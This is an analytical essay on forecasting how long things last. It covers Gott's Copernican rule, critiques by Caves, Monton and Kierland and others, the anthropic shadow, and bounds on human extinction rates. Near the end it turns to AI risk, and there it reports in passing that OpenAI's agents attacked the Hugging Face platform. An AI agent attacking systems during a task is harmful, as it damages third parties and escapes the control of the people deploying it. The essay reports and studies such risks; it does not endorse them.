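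Both men could be right about their own predictions. Gott's 95% ranges may well have worked for nearly all 24 dogs, for the reason Ord gives, while his 50% forecast was badly wrong for the oldest six. But Gott's defence is hard to reconcile with how he used the rule elsewhere. Anyone who learns that a dog is 12 can tell that it is old, so it is no longer a random dog from the list. The same would be true of the Berlin Wall if people knew how long such walls usually last. The exemption Gott claims for old dogs therefore applies whenever someone can tell whether something is young or old for its kind.

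### Monton and Kierland's defence

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), argue that Gott never meant his rule to apply regardless of other knowledge. They point to his reply to Buch, where he agreed that it does not work for an atom with a known decay rate. They defend the rule for cases of real ignorance, and give the example of a visitor to an alien park who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks beside two geysers show that one has been erupting for ten minutes and the other for ten years. Monton and Kierland think the visitor should expect the ten-minute geyser to stop first.

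One argument for the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers should make the same forecast on a Monday as on a Tuesday. If the visitor then learns that the clock shows years instead of minutes, the forecast should change only its unit and keep the same numbers. Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior meets both conditions.

They apply these conditions to the geysers that are erupting now, so they do not need Caves's extra factor of T. They accept that rationality does not require this choice, and that someone else could apply the same conditions to all geysers that ever exist. This is a fair answer to the charge that Gott miscounted. But they also concede Caves's larger point, because the forecast now comes from the visitor's prior, and arriving at a random moment does not justify that prior.

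Monton and Kierland also question whether the factor of T is always right. It rests on the assumption that geysers start at random times throughout history. If the visitor knew that every geyser that will ever exist is erupting now, long-lasting ones would not be over-represented, and no correction would be needed. They admit that this case is far-fetched, but more realistic information about when things start could also change the size of the correction.

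Monton had earlier criticised the argument. *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush 2001) claimed that it refutes itself and wrongly assumes that humanity will not last for ever, and that some versions conflict with Bayesian updating. In January 2005 Monton added a note saying that he now thought the argument "mostly right" when no other information is available. His paper with Kierland answers the objection about updating, at least for the 1/T prior. With that prior, a visitor who applies the rule after ten minutes, waits ten more and updates gets the same forecast as someone who first applies it after twenty.

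The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that any link between age and remaining life is a factual claim and so needs data. Without data, he would make no forecast for either geyser. Monton and Kierland reply that he should then be no more surprised to see the ten-year geyser stop in front of him than the ten-minute one. They find that position consistent but hard to believe.

Monton and Kierland themselves suggest another explanation for the surprise. Gott notes that of the five Wonders of the World still standing when ancient writers listed them, only the oldest, the pyramids, survives. They suggest that people find this example convincing because they infer that the pyramids are very solidly built, and solid buildings last. Monton and Kierland grant that a similar inference may partly explain the reaction to the geysers. If so, that reaction is weaker support for a prior meant to express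 complete ignorance.

Monton and Kierland also make the more modest claim that a greater age often justifies expecting a longer future, even when Gott's formula gives the wrong numbers. For example, a couple married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks. This claim is the broad Lindy effect, and they accept that it fails for people past infancy.

### Two plays at once

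*Against the Copernicans* argues that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose one play has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. Gott's rule gives the older play a 91% chance of still running in 10 weeks, and the younger play a 50% chance. But the two plays have been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both will still be running then. The last two chances can be equal only if the older play is certain to be running whenever the younger one is, which is implausible for two unrelated plays.

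Several readers replied that the rule does not apply to the combination, because it depends on two things that can each end. If the plays are independent, the chance that both are still running is 91% × 50%, or about 45%. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, who wrote the post, answered that anything can be part of such a combination. He argued that if knowing this counts as extra information, nobody can ever use the rule, and if it does not count, the rule leads to absurd results.

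His dilemma is too strong, because a person can consistently use Gott's rule for each play and multiply the results, as long as they do not also use it for the pair. But they must decide which things the rule applies to before they calculate, and they cannot base that decision on ignorance. Norton's example of a glass of wine and water raises the same difficulty, because the answer depends on which description of the mixture people choose to be ignorant about.

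### How the best guess depends on the distribution

Most everyday forecasts start from some knowledge of how long similar things last. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people use this knowledge. They asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from an amount so far, such as a man's lifespan from his current age. For most topics, they collected real data and calculated the median total that a Bayesian would predict from each amount.

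The best rule for these predictions depended on the shape of the distribution. Human lifespans and film running times roughly follow a bell curve, so the best guess for a young man's lifespan is close to the average, and for a very old man's it is slightly more than his present age. The money that films earn and the length of poems follow a power law, with many small values and a few enormous ones, so the best guess for the total is a fixed multiple of the amount so far.

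The reigns of pharaohs and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives roughly follow an Erlang distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls exponentially. In the model that Griffiths and Tenenbaum used, the best guess of the total adds the same number of years to the time served so far, however long that is. The table compares these rules with Gott's, which always doubles the time so far.

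| Distribution | Amount so far | Best guess of the total | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | A man aged 18 | About 75 years | 36 years |
| Power law | A film that has earned $6 million | About $9 million | $12 million |
| Erlang | A pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years | About 17 years | 22 years |

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the calculated ones for lifespans, running times, film earnings, poems and House terms. They were also close for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve. For pharaohs' reigns, the students correctly added a constant, but it was too large. A separate group of 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, and a distribution based on that mistake closely matched the original answers.

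More than half of the students said that a marriage would last "forever", so Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not analyse the answers about marriage. They had no agreed distribution for time spent on hold to a telephone box office, but the students' answers fitted a power law best.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people do not use a 1/T prior for everything. A later reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, proposes that the accuracy of people's predictions came mainly from averaging many answers. That would weaken the claim about individual minds, but the best guess would still depend on the distribution.

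Their calculations also follow Buch's method, without Caves's extra factor of T. Omitting the factor makes little difference for lifespans but a large one for films. If someone's chance of hearing about a film is proportional to its final earnings, the same distribution gives a best guess of about $16 million for the film that has earned $6 million so far. So even with good data, a forecaster has to consider how they came to hear about the case.

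### When nobody can identify a time scale

Caves, Gott, and Monton and Kierland nearly agree about when to use the rule. Caves requires that nobody can identify a time scale, while Gott says that there may be one but he does not know what it is. Jaynes's exchange of minutes for years is a practical test of either condition. Someone who would accept the exchange for an alien geyser would refuse it for a dog, a marriage or a president, because they know roughly how long these last.

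Partial knowledge of a time scale can change a forecast considerably. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves suggests that an established journal might face a constant hazard of about 1 in 60 a year, since its editors and readers change over roughly a human lifetime. That gives it a 13% chance of another 123 years. He also tries a compromise in which the hazard falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule, and gets 31%. The chance of another 492 years is 20% under Gott's rule, 0.03% with a constant hazard and 3% with the compromise. Caves claims only that a forecaster should try to include what they know, not that either alternative is correct.

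An upper limit on lifespans matters less when the thing is young. Monton and Kierland note that the sun's finite life limits how long anything on Earth can last. Suppose that limit is ten billion years, and a 1/T² prior applies to all shorter lifespans. A geyser aged 1,000 years has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. At one billion years the chance is 44%, and at four billion it is 17%. Gott's rule can therefore be a good approximation over a wide range of ages but fail as the age approaches the limit.

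Gott argues that humankind meets his condition because nobody has data on how long other intelligent species last. But biologists have data on mammals, whose species last about two million years on average. Gott calculates that if humankind faced the same constant risk of extinction as other mammals, it would have a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He finds the similarity to his own range sobering. The upper limits nearly agree, but his lower limit of 5,100 years is about a tenth of the mammal figure. The chance of human extinction in the next 1,000 years is about 0.5% under Gott's rule and about 0.05% based on the mammal figures.

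## When the moment of observation is not random

Gott justified his random-moment premise by counting places. By definition, few places are special and many are ordinary, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. This reasoning misleads anyone who is observing because something special is happening. Gott warned, for example, that wedding guests should not apply the rule to the marriage just after the vows.

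The rule can still apply when the moment of observation is special. In the alien park that Monton and Kierland imagine, a ranger takes a visitor to see a geyser at the moment it shoots purple liquid, which happens exactly once during its eruption. The visitor doesn't know whether this moment comes early or late, so it gives no clue to how much of the eruption remains, and the rule still applies. Wedding guests shouldn't use the rule, because they know the marriage is just starting. A stranger who comes across a one-minute-old marriage by chance shouldn't use it either, but only because people already know that marriages usually last for years.

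Monton and Kierland explain the guest's error with the example of a tour bus. A visitor knows that either all geysers erupt for an hour or all erupt for years, but not which. The bus takes the visitor to see a geyser start, waits a few minutes and leaves. The visitor would have seen those minutes in either case, so seeing them favours neither possibility. If the bus had happened to pass a geyser that had just started, seeing it would have favoured the one-hour possibility, because a passer-by rarely catches the first minutes of an eruption that lasts for years.

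### Questions asked near a beginning

Suppose people always ask about a technology at a random moment in its first ten years, however long it goes on to last. The probability density of a question at age A is then 1/10 per year for every lifespan T longer than A. Under Gott's premise it is 1/T. Multiplying the prior by each of these gives, for lifespans longer than A:

First-decade questions: posterior for T ∝ prior for T × 1/10

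Random-moment questions: posterior for T ∝ prior for T × 1/T

The 1/10 is the same for every lifespan, so it cancels. The technology's age only rules out shorter lifespans, which leaves the general formula S(A + t)/S(A).

For example, suppose a five-year-old technology is equally likely to last 20 years or 200 in total. If people ask about it at a random moment in its life, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of 20 years, and the chance that it lasts another 20 is 9%. If people ask only in the first decade, the odds stay even and the chance is 50%. Caves and Gott's dispute over the extra factor of T also disappears in this second case, because all technologies that last at least ten years have the same ten-year window for questions, so longer-lasting ones are no more likely to come up.

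Asking only during a technology's first decade also removes the guarantee behind Gott's 95% range, which requires forecasts from every stage of the technology's life. If a technology lasts 200 years, any range calculated before year five ends too early, so half of all first-decade forecasts fail. If it lasts 400 years or more, they all fail.

Gott and Monton both draw conclusions from how new a technology is. In his paper on human spaceflight, Gott warned that the programme was young and might end before people settled beyond Earth, and he recommended building a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) quotes Monton, who agreed and argued that technology has not existed for long, so without other evidence people should expect it not to last long, although they can improve its chances. Both conclusions lose their support if people are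 asking how long the technology will last because they have noticed that it is new.

Many questions about advanced AI are of this kind. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and brought AI systems to a mass audience, and people soon asked how long such products would last. Gott's rule gives a four-year-old product an even chance of disappearing within four more years. But people would have asked the question at that age regardless of whether chatbots were going to last ten years or a thousand.

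When people ask how long the world will go without AGI, or without a disaster caused by AI, the timing of their question is related to the stage that period has reached. The period began long before chatbots, and people may be asking now because AI systems have recently become more capable. If that progress means the period is nearly over, they are asking near its end. Relatives who gather at a hospital bed are in a similar position, and a forecast based only on the patient's age would give them too much hope. Only direct evidence about AI systems can settle whether this period is also near its end.

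### Is this century unusually influential?

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar question about our place in human history. He considered when someone who cares mainly about the distant future should want to spend resources. One time is more influential than another if such a person would rather give money, for immediate use, to a like-minded person living at the first time than to one living at the second. A time's influence depends on what people know then as well as on what is at stake.

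He identified two views that would make the present the most influential time of all. The first is that people will soon build a superintelligent AI, and its goals or those of its controllers will determine the rest of history. The second is that humanity can now destroy itself but will be much safer if it survives the coming period.

MacAskill gave both views a very low prior. He took a trillion years as the limit, roughly when the last stars will form, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. This implies at least a million expected centuries, so the prior for any one of them is 1 in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that future raises the prior to 1 in 100,000. Getting from there to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

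MacAskill doubted that such evidence exists. People who lived through the Reformation or the world wars could also have thought their time decisive. If uninfluential times produce equally impressive signs 1% of the time, those signs multiply the odds that a time is influential by at most 100. He allowed for some unusual features of the present, such as its rapid economic growth, and ended with a probability between 0.1% and 1%.

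Ord replied in a comment on the post that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and that the prior spreads probability over time in the wrong way. Extinction can happen only once, and a permanent takeover by one set of values would prevent later ones, so the chance that a given century is decisive should fall with time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none was decisive, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1 in 2,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 4,000. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to about 5% and 2.5%.

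Ord's prior, Laplace's rule, puts 91% of the chance of a decisive event in the first ten centuries and 8% in the next ninety. He first described it incorrectly as giving each order of magnitude of time an equal chance, but his next comment correctly said that the chance for century n declines in proportion to 1/n². If the count starts at the origin of the species, the rule therefore implies that a decisive event would probably have come very early. Davidson found the same fault in the rule's forecasts of AGI.

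MacAskill answered that Ord had changed the question from whether we live at the most influential time to whether a decisive event happens this century. Using Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would give themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they expected billions of successors. With exactly three people, the rule also gives a total probability of only 3/4 that one of them is the strongest, although one of them must be. Another commenter illustrated the distinction by noting that the first year in which anyone is called Steve is probably early, but the year with the most Steves need not be.

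Ord accepted that his rule does not suit superlatives in a population of known size. But he pointed out that a century in which humanity died out could well be the most influential. If such a century had an even chance of being the most influential, then a prior of 1 in 100,000 for this century would limit the chance of extinction this century to 1 in 50,000. Assuming a long future should not be enough to establish that extinction is so unlikely.

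In March 2020 MacAskill restated his prior as 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, based on the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were a random member of everyone who ever lives. The restatement matters because short futures dominate the average of 1/n. If civilisation is equally likely to last 2,000 centuries or a million, that average is about 1 in 4,000, whereas dividing 1 by the average length gives 1 in 501,000. MacAskill therefore limited his claim to cases where this century is the most influential and an enormous future follows. The narrower claim avoids Ord's objection about extinction but still makes an imminent, permanent takeover by one set of values look very unlikely.

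MacAskill treats our century as a random draw from all centuries, while Ord starts from the knowledge that 2,000 centuries are behind us and an unknown number are ahead. But if a million centuries lie ahead, ours is among the first 0.2%, so anyone who accepts MacAskill's long future already knows that we are unusually early. MacAskill conceded that models in which being early matters could overwhelm his prior. The remaining dispute is about how much more influence early people have, which neither prior determines.

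MacAskill returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022). The notes *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* call it unfortunate that MacAskill gives no real figures for his prior or his final probability. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) finds unresolved ambiguities in the chapter's definition of influence and criticises both of its main arguments.

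### The anthropic shadow

An observer's position can also be informative when some endings leave nobody to observe them. Nobody on Earth can find evidence of a past disaster that wiped out life there for good. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are.

Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model has a chance P of a vast volcanic eruption in a given period, and a chance Q that humanity survives it. Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%. Half of all possible histories then have no eruption, and another 5% have one that people survive. Among the histories with survivors, only 5 in 55, or 9%, include an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times that. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

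Ćirković and colleagues apply the idea to hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and whose frequency is uncertain and estimated mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares all qualify to some degree. Evidence from beyond Earth, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies, reduces the problem. They say much less about dangers that people create, including AI, because the distant past provides little data on them.

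Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 9% but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. The 9% is the chance of an eruption in the record if P is 50%, but survivors need to know how probable different values of P are, given their record.

Suppose people have survived 11 such periods with one eruption, and want to compare a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/11. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11, so survival favours the lower value by 281 to 1. Given survival, the chance of exactly one eruption is 39% if P is 1/2 and 10% if P is 1/11, which favours the higher value by 3.9 to 1. Together, these favour the lower value by 72 to 1. One head in 11 tosses of a bent coin, where the observer's survival is not at stake, would give the same ratio.

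According to Thomas, the argument for the shadow includes the 3.9 but leaves out the 281. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a similar complaint, agreeing that survivors see fewer disasters but doubting that this biases their estimate.

A familiar analogy for the shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns nothing about small ones. Thomas replies that the analogy depends on where the net came from. If its makers designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, the existence of people today is evidence about the hazards humanity had to survive.

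He also imagines Jill, a Martian whose life has never depended on Earth's volcanoes, studying the same record as Jack, who lives on Earth. Unlike Jack, Jill could have found a dead planet, but they have the same facts about eruptions. The only relevant fact they don't share is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So Jack should trust the record if Jill should.

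### Eighty years of survival

The disagreement is clearest when the record contains no disasters at all. Suppose someone gives equal credence to an annual extinction hazard of 1% and one of 0.01%, and humanity then survives for 80 years. The chance of this is 0.99^80, or 45%, at the higher hazard, and 0.9999^80, or 99%, at the lower. Ordinary updating gives:

Probability of the 1% hazard = 0.448 / (0.448 + 0.992) = 31%

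Under a full selection effect, anyone who asks after 80 years was bound to find that humanity had survived. Survival then has a probability of 1 under either hazard, so the higher hazard keeps its 50% probability. The chance of extinction in the next 80 years is therefore 28%, compared with 18% when survival counts as evidence for the lower hazard.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that a disaster would leave somebody alive to ask about it with probability Q, and that we count only histories in which somebody is left to ask. The table shows the probability that the hazard is 1%, given 80 years without a disaster.

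| Chance that somebody is left to ask | Considering only histories with observers | Ordinary updating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 38% | 31% |
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 0% | 50% | 31% |

The two columns differ because ordinary updating counts the existence of an observer at the end as evidence for the lower hazard, while the selection calculation assumes it. It counts as evidence in ordinary updating because an observer was less likely to exist at the higher hazard.

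Sometimes it is right to take survival for granted. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns nothing from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. Similarly, a Martian who searched many planets for one still inhabited after 80 years, and was sure to find one, should answer 50%, while a Martian who had watched Earth from the start should answer 31%. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this selection problem arises for any set of things, not just for observers.

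Thomas finds the same assumption in a 2019 model of human extinction by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. In one version, humans need a fixed time before they can study their own past, and the calculation assumes that they reached that stage. If they have only just reached it, their survival has a probability of 1 whatever the hazard, so it provides no evidence of how high the hazard is. Thomas objects that reaching the stage is evidence of a low hazard.

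Thomas's own argument includes a step that some philosophers would dispute. If Jack doesn't yet know which person he is, learning that he is Jack would give him reason to favour worlds with fewer people, because his chance of being Jack is one in ten in a world of ten people and one in a hundred in a world of a hundred. Fatal disasters reduce the number of people, so this could raise his estimate of the hazard. Thomas avoids this shift by requiring people to match their beliefs to known chances once they know who they are, and he accepts that this choice is controversial.

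Someone who lives through all 80 years can test the answers by deciding at the start what to believe if they survive. They should plan to give the higher hazard a probability of 31%. Answering 50% at the end would contradict that plan, although they would have learned only that they survived. *Anthropically blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the shadow reflectively inconsistent. The discussion there treats the Cold War as a harder case for people born later, who could not have made such a plan before it began. Jill's example still applies to them, because it compares people with the same evidence and doesn't require anyone to have been alive at the start.

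Even for events that nobody could survive, correcting for the shadow may not change the estimate much. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would destroy every planet nearby. Some physicists argued that particle colliders could not trigger it, because more energetic cosmic rays have struck Earth for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reject that argument because nobody would have been left to observe a collapse. They prefer Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 method, which uses the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. The method gives an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Thomas calculates that ordinary updating on the universe's survival gives 4.5 billion, less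 than twice as long.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but finds its direct effect limited. He estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, for example by starting runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, survival gives no special reason to think that Earth is so fragile, although evidence about the climate still could.

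## When the hazard changes over time

In the example of 80 years of survival, each candidate hazard was constant. If the hazard is rising, a long record still shows that it used to be low, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast it is rising.

### Hazards that grow with age

Ord extends his atom of unknown half-life to things that wear out. Suppose the hazard at age x is k × x^β, where the exponent β is known and k could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. If β is 1, the hazard doubles whenever the age doubles. The area under the hazard curve up to age x is kx^(β + 1)/(β + 1). Averaging the chance of survival over all values of k, as for the atom, gives for large x:

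S(x) ≈ (β + 1) / (K x^(β + 1))

This is a Pareto tail with α = β + 1, so the Lindy effect still holds. If β is 1, the chance of lasting as long again is 25%, and the median remaining life is 0.41 times the age. If β is 4, so that doubling the age multiplies the hazard by 16, the chance is 3% and the median is 0.15 times the age. The median still grows in proportion to age, from 1.5 years at age 10 to 15 years at age 100.

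The reason is that survival lowers the estimate of k faster than age raises the hazard. When β is 1, the average estimate of k at age A is about 2/A². At age 10 the estimate is 0.02, which gives a hazard of 0.2 a year. At age 100 it is 0.0002, which gives a hazard of 0.02 a year. An observer can therefore know that a thing becomes more fragile every year and still reasonably expect it to last longer the older it gets.

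Exponential growth removes this effect. Suppose the hazard is k × e^(gx), where g is a known growth rate. The area under the curve up to age x is then k(e^(gx) − 1)/g, and averaging over k gives, if K is large:

S(x) ≈ g / (K (e^(gx) − 1))

At advanced ages the 1 hardly matters, so S(x) falls in proportion to e^(−gx), as it would with a constant hazard. The observer's effective hazard at age A is:

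h(A) ≈ g / (1 − e^(−gA))

While A is small, this is close to 1/A, the hazard under Gott's rule. As A grows, it approaches g, because each further year of survival lowers the estimate of k by a factor of e^g while growth raises the hazard by the same factor. The table shows the result for a hazard that doubles every ten years (g is about 0.069 a year).

| Age in years | Effective hazard per year | Median remaining life | Median under Gott's rule |
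|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 0.14 | 5.8 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 0.09 | 8.1 years | 20 years |
| 50 | 0.07 | 9.8 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 0.07 | 10.0 years | 100 years |

The median remaining life never exceeds the time the hazard takes to double. A minimum hazard also limits the median, but here the limit holds even though k can be arbitrarily close to zero. The limit depends on the prior. With a density proportional to 1/√k, which favours small values, the effective hazard settles at g/2 and the median at two doubling times. Ord suggests that exponential growth in the hazard, as in Gompertz's law, may explain why human lifespans do not show the Lindy effect.

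Growth can also begin late in a thing's life. Suppose the hazard has been constant for A years and now starts to double every ten. The record still rules out a high starting level, and Gott's rule still works if t is replaced by the number of years at the old hazard that would carry the same total risk:

Equivalent years = (e^(gt) − 1) / g

The next century then carries as much risk as about 14,800 ordinary years. For something 300,000 years old, the chance of ending within that century is 14,800/314,800, or 4.7%, compared with 0.03% if the hazard stays constant. The median remaining life drops from 300,000 years to 143. If the thing had already lasted ten times as long, that median would be only 33 years longer.

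### A new source of danger

A hazard can also rise suddenly, as it did when the new port sent heavier lorries across the bridge. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so Gott's rule gives it a 100/300,100 chance, or 0.03%, of ending within a century. But suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new source of danger began five years ago, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species in its first year.

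Under Davidson's formula, with M at 1,000 and five quiet years so far, the chance of another 100 quiet years from the new source is 1,004/1,104, which leaves a 9.1% chance that the danger ends humanity in that time. Multiplying by the 10% probability that the danger exists gives 0.91%. Adding the 0.03% from the old record brings the total to 0.94%, about 28 times the original figure, and the new source accounts for 96% of it.

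The table varies both inputs.

| Probability that the new danger exists | First-year probability 1/100 | First-year probability 1/1,000 | First-year probability 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 0.94% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.6% | 0.53% |

The long record barely affects most of these totals. If humanity were three million years old instead of 300,000, the central figure would fall only from 0.94% to 0.91%. If the new danger has a first-year probability of 1 in 1,000, the old record contributes more than the danger only when the probability that the danger exists is below about 1 in 270.

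More quiet years would lower the estimated risk substantially only if the initial estimate were high. After 95 more quiet years, the central estimate for the following century would still be 0.80%. With a first-year probability of 1 in 100, the total would fall from 4.9% to 1.9%, because a century of survival is fairly strong evidence against a hazard of that size.

A change of regime can also lower the risk, since medicine or asteroid detection might remove some of the dangers that earlier people faced. But if the old record implies a risk of only 0.03% a century, removing all of it lowers the total by 0.03 percentage points, whereas a new danger can add far more. Uncertainty about whether the regime has changed therefore raises the forecast risk, unless new dangers are extremely unlikely or very small.

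### A bound on natural extinction

The case for a low natural hazard does not have to depend on Gott's rule. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the length of humanity's survival to rule out high extinction rates, without choosing a prior. They assume that the rate is constant, then find the rates at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

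The records start at four different points. The shortest begins with fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia, and the longest covers the whole genus *Homo*, treated as one lineage.

| Length of record | Starting point | Yearly rate at a tenth of the likelihood | Yearly rate at a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Fossils from Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | Fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
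| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 million years | Origin of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.11% a century. These are upper limits, so the true rate could be much lower. The bound from the genus *Homo* is less direct, because the genus survived while several of its species died out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the limits against other evidence. Estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike roughly every six million years. The exception is very large volcanic eruptions, which one estimate puts at one every 17,000 years, well above the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. They argue that such eruptions need not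 kill everyone, and note that people in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous eruption 74,000 years ago. They also find that survivorship bias would have little effect on the limits unless observers almost never appear early.

The limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change and other man-made risks because our ancestors did not face them. Their method allows the rate to vary, but the survival record then limits only its average over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a year that began 80 years ago adds 0.8 to the area under the hazard curve, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year allows an area of 2.3 over 200,000 years. Surviving that long therefore does not rule out a present hazard of 1% a year.

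They suspect that man-made risks are larger, though they accept that this is more speculative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If we assume that only one such war in 1,000 would lead to extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times the loosest limit for natural causes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more destructive weapons possible.

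### Growth in AI capability

If advanced AI is a possible source of danger, we can look at the systems themselves for evidence of whether that source is changing over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

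*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such models. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same tasks.

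In November 2026 METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

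The pace itself may have changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that an internal index of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, but outsiders cannot fully check that explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

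Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth of what AI can do. He calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only for work that takes a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The time-horizon scale is also open to question. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. When a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for several such errors in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

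The case against stationarity does not depend on settling these disputes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the kind of real work that Naam prefers, estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A year without incident with the March systems is therefore weak evidence about a year with the October systems or their successors.

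But the hazard need not grow at the same rate as capability, because it depends both on how often AI systems could cause a disaster and on how often safeguards would fail to stop them. Suppose greater capability doubles the number of dangerous opportunities each year. If better safeguards halve the chance of failure at each opportunity every year, the hazard stays constant. If they cut that chance by only 40%, the hazard grows by 20% a year, because 2 × 0.6 is 1.2. If they cut it by 60%, the hazard falls by 20% a year.

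Safeguards are changing as well. OpenAI reports that its documented safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But hours of work measure effort rather than how well the safeguards hold, so we can't tell from them which of these cases applies.

The relation between capability and hazard may not be smooth either. A model might pose no risk of extinction until it can carry out a long plan without help, and a substantial risk soon afterwards. The exponential formula therefore needs the growth rate of the hazard itself. Using a four-month doubling time for capability instead would give an even chance of disaster within about four months, however long the world had survived, and none of these measurements supports that conclusion.

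### How often do regimes change?

A defender of the persistence prior can accept the arithmetic but dispute the 10%. People have often announced that a new invention made the past irrelevant, and things have then continued much as before. On this view, the probability of a regime change should be estimated from how often such changes have happened.

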